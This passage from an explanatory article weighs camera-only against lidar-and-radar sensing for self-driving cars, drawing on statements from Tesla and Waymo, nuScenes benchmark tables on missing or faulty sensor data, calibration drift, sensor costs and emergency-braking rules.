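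Another argument for using only cameras is that people drive with their eyes, so images must contain enough information to drive at least as well as a person. Elluswamy went further in early 2026, saying that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" and that the cameras already provide enough information, according to Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026). He thinks the hard part is understanding the scene and predicting what other road users will do, according to Krivonosov's *Tesla emphasizes AI over sensors for autonomous driving future* (2026).

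Uber's crash in Tempe and Waymo's entries into closed lanes support him on that last point, because the main failures were in the software, not the sensors' measurements. Understanding a scene is hard, but the cameras' information can also be insufficient, because glare and dense fog can remove some of it before any network receives the image.

### Waymo's reply

Dolgov accepts the comparison with human drivers. In his 2026 talk, he called cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for a driver-assistance product or for roughly human performance. But he said that for a driverless car meant to be much safer than a person, weak sensing "leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early". He didn't name Tesla.

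He reasons that each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes about ten times as much effort as the last. A system can therefore improve quickly at first and still stall before it is good enough to drive without supervision. Musk also speaks of a "march of the nines", so they disagree about where camera-only systems will stall. Dolgov gave no measurements of how a camera-only system's reliability improves, and Tesla's driverless record is too short to provide them.

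He did show cases in which lidar detected people whom the camera could barely see, including a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. In another case, a branch got stuck to a Waymo car and the car's wipers couldn't remove it, so the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Waymo chose these examples, so they can't show how often such cases occur. The branch is still a strong example, because better AI wouldn't let a camera see through a covered lens. A camera-only car would have to rely on other cameras with overlapping views, or stop.

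Dolgov also said that the sensors are "not backups to each other", since each adds something different to one combined view. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai had earlier, in Fortune (2025), called lidar and radar "an additional safety net". The two descriptions are compatible, because lidar can improve the combined view every day and also keep the car moving when a camera lens is covered. Driving with a covered lens is possible only if Waymo trains its software to work with a sensor missing.

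Waymo responds to Elluswamy's claim that AI is the main problem by saying that it has tried the same methods. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company experimented with networks that go directly from sensor data to steering and concluded that they don't offer enough safety guarantees.

The objection to radar is weaker now, because the radar that Musk said would be better than cameras alone exists. Mobileye's imaging radar makes half a million detections a second across a 170-degree view and measures height as well as direction, so it can recognise a stationary vehicle under a bridge, according to AEE Mobility's *Mobileye*. Older radars handled that situation worst.

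### When a fusion network loses a sensor

Researchers can test some of these claims by removing one sensor's data from a network trained on both. The table gives nuScenes accuracy (mAP × 100) for three networks. The first two sets of results come from *ModalPatch* (2026), and MambaFusion's single-sensor scores are calculated from the percentages that Narayanan and colleagues report.

| Network | Cameras and lidar | Lidar only | Cameras only |
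|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 63.8 | 50.4 |

All three relied more on lidar than on cameras. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found the same for BEVFusion by blocking the sensors' views. CMT could detect almost nothing without lidar, even with its cameras working perfectly. MambaFusion did much better, partly because it was trained with one sensor's data randomly hidden, so it learned to work without that sensor.

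Even MambaFusion's 50.4 is lower than the 55.0 that Cao and colleagues' dedicated camera-only detector scored on the same data. The comparison is rough because the two use different image networks, but it suggests that, without a separate camera system like Mobileye's, a car whose lidar fails may detect objects less well than one designed for cameras alone.

Brief interruptions in sensor data also lower detection scores. *ModalPatch* dropped each sensor's data at random, and with a 10 per cent drop rate BEVFusion's score fell from 68.7 to 60.7. At 50 per cent it fell to 27.7, though both sensors were then missing in about a quarter of the frames, and a network without memory can detect nothing in those frames. The paper proposes predicting the missing features from earlier frames. At the 50 per cent rate, this raised CMT's score from 27.2 to 44.2, but BEVFusion's only from 27.7 to 31.4.

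### When a sensor supplies bad data

A sensor that supplies wrong data can do more harm than one that supplies none. Narayanan and colleagues list results for four networks from a benchmark that adds artificial faults to nuScenes. BEVFormer uses only cameras, and the other three also use lidar.

| Fault | BEVFormer | TransFusion | BEVFusion | MambaFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 66.4 | 68.5 | 74.9 |
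| Snow | 5.7 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 65.2 |
| Motion blur | 19.8 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 73.8 |
| Lidar loses part of its view | – | 24.6 | 27.2 | 46.0 |
| Lidar points wrongly corrected for the car's movement | – | 9.0 | 27.6 | 51.0 |

The last two faults affect only lidar, so BEVFormer should keep its normal score of 41.7. TransFusion and BEVFusion fell well below that, even though their camera images were still good. This is the best experimental support for Musk's warning about conflicting sensors. But MambaFusion stayed above BEVFormer in both cases, which suggests that the problem is how a network handles bad data rather than the use of two sensors. When snow or blur spoiled the camera images, all three fusion networks kept most of their accuracy, while BEVFormer lost more than half.

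*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) also reports that fusing a corrupted sensor can work worse than using one good sensor alone. Its network, which estimates how much to trust each sensor, lost 1.2 percentage points when a sensor failed, compared with about 5 for an earlier method. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module to BEVFusion to handle missing or corrupted data from either sensor, and reports large gains over earlier designs.

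Karpathy's concern about calibration also has some basis. Heat, vibration and strain on the mountings can turn a sensor by 0.5 to 2 degrees over time, according to Narayanan and colleagues. They measured the effect of misalignment with the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, speed and other properties. When the cameras were out of place by 1 degree and 10 centimetres, one version of their network's score fell from 73.2 to 67.9. A module that learns to realign the two sensors' features limited the fall to 3.2 points.

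This problem remains without lidar, because even a slight camera tilt causes errors in the distances estimated from the road surface. Lidar at least gives the software a second measurement that could reveal the tilt.

### Prices, carmakers and rules

Cost matters most to companies that want very large fleets. Americans take more than 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips a year, and serving that market would eventually require millions of vehicles, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Electrek has heard that Waymo is close to getting the total cost of a car, including sensors and computers, to about $60,000, and puts Tesla's cost advantage at around $20,000 per car. That would be $20 billion for a million cars, but only 10 cents a mile if each car lasts 200,000 miles. A small improvement in reliability or insurance costs could offset that.

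Dolgov argues that sensor prices are falling too quickly to justify a long-term plan that leaves the sensors out. He says that Waymo has built six generations of hardware, each much cheaper than the one before. A single lidar for driver assistance costs far less than a robotaxi's full set. The Chinese manufacturer Hesai priced its ATX model at under $200 for 2025. At that price, the strongest remaining cost arguments against lidar are about installation, calibration and software.

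Some carmakers are dropping lidar while others are adding it. Volvo said in November 2025 that it was dropping lidar from its EX90 because the supplier, Luminar, had failed to meet its contract. The decision illustrates Karpathy's point about supply chains, but it isn't evidence that the lidar was useless. A month later, Rivian announced that it would add lidar to its R2 from late 2026 to get more detailed 3D data and a backup for its other sensors. XPeng's robotaxi has no lidar.

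Mobileye compares the options by cost and average time between failures. It considers lidar-based systems reliable but too expensive for the wider market, and camera-only systems affordable but harder to make reliable. Mobileye sells a combination of the two, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Regulators can leave the choice of sensors to carmakers by setting performance tests. The US rule on automatic emergency braking, issued in 2024, specifies situations in which a new car must avoid hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, including pedestrians in the dark, but doesn't prescribe a type of sensor. Such a rule favours lidar or radar only if cameras can't pass the test.
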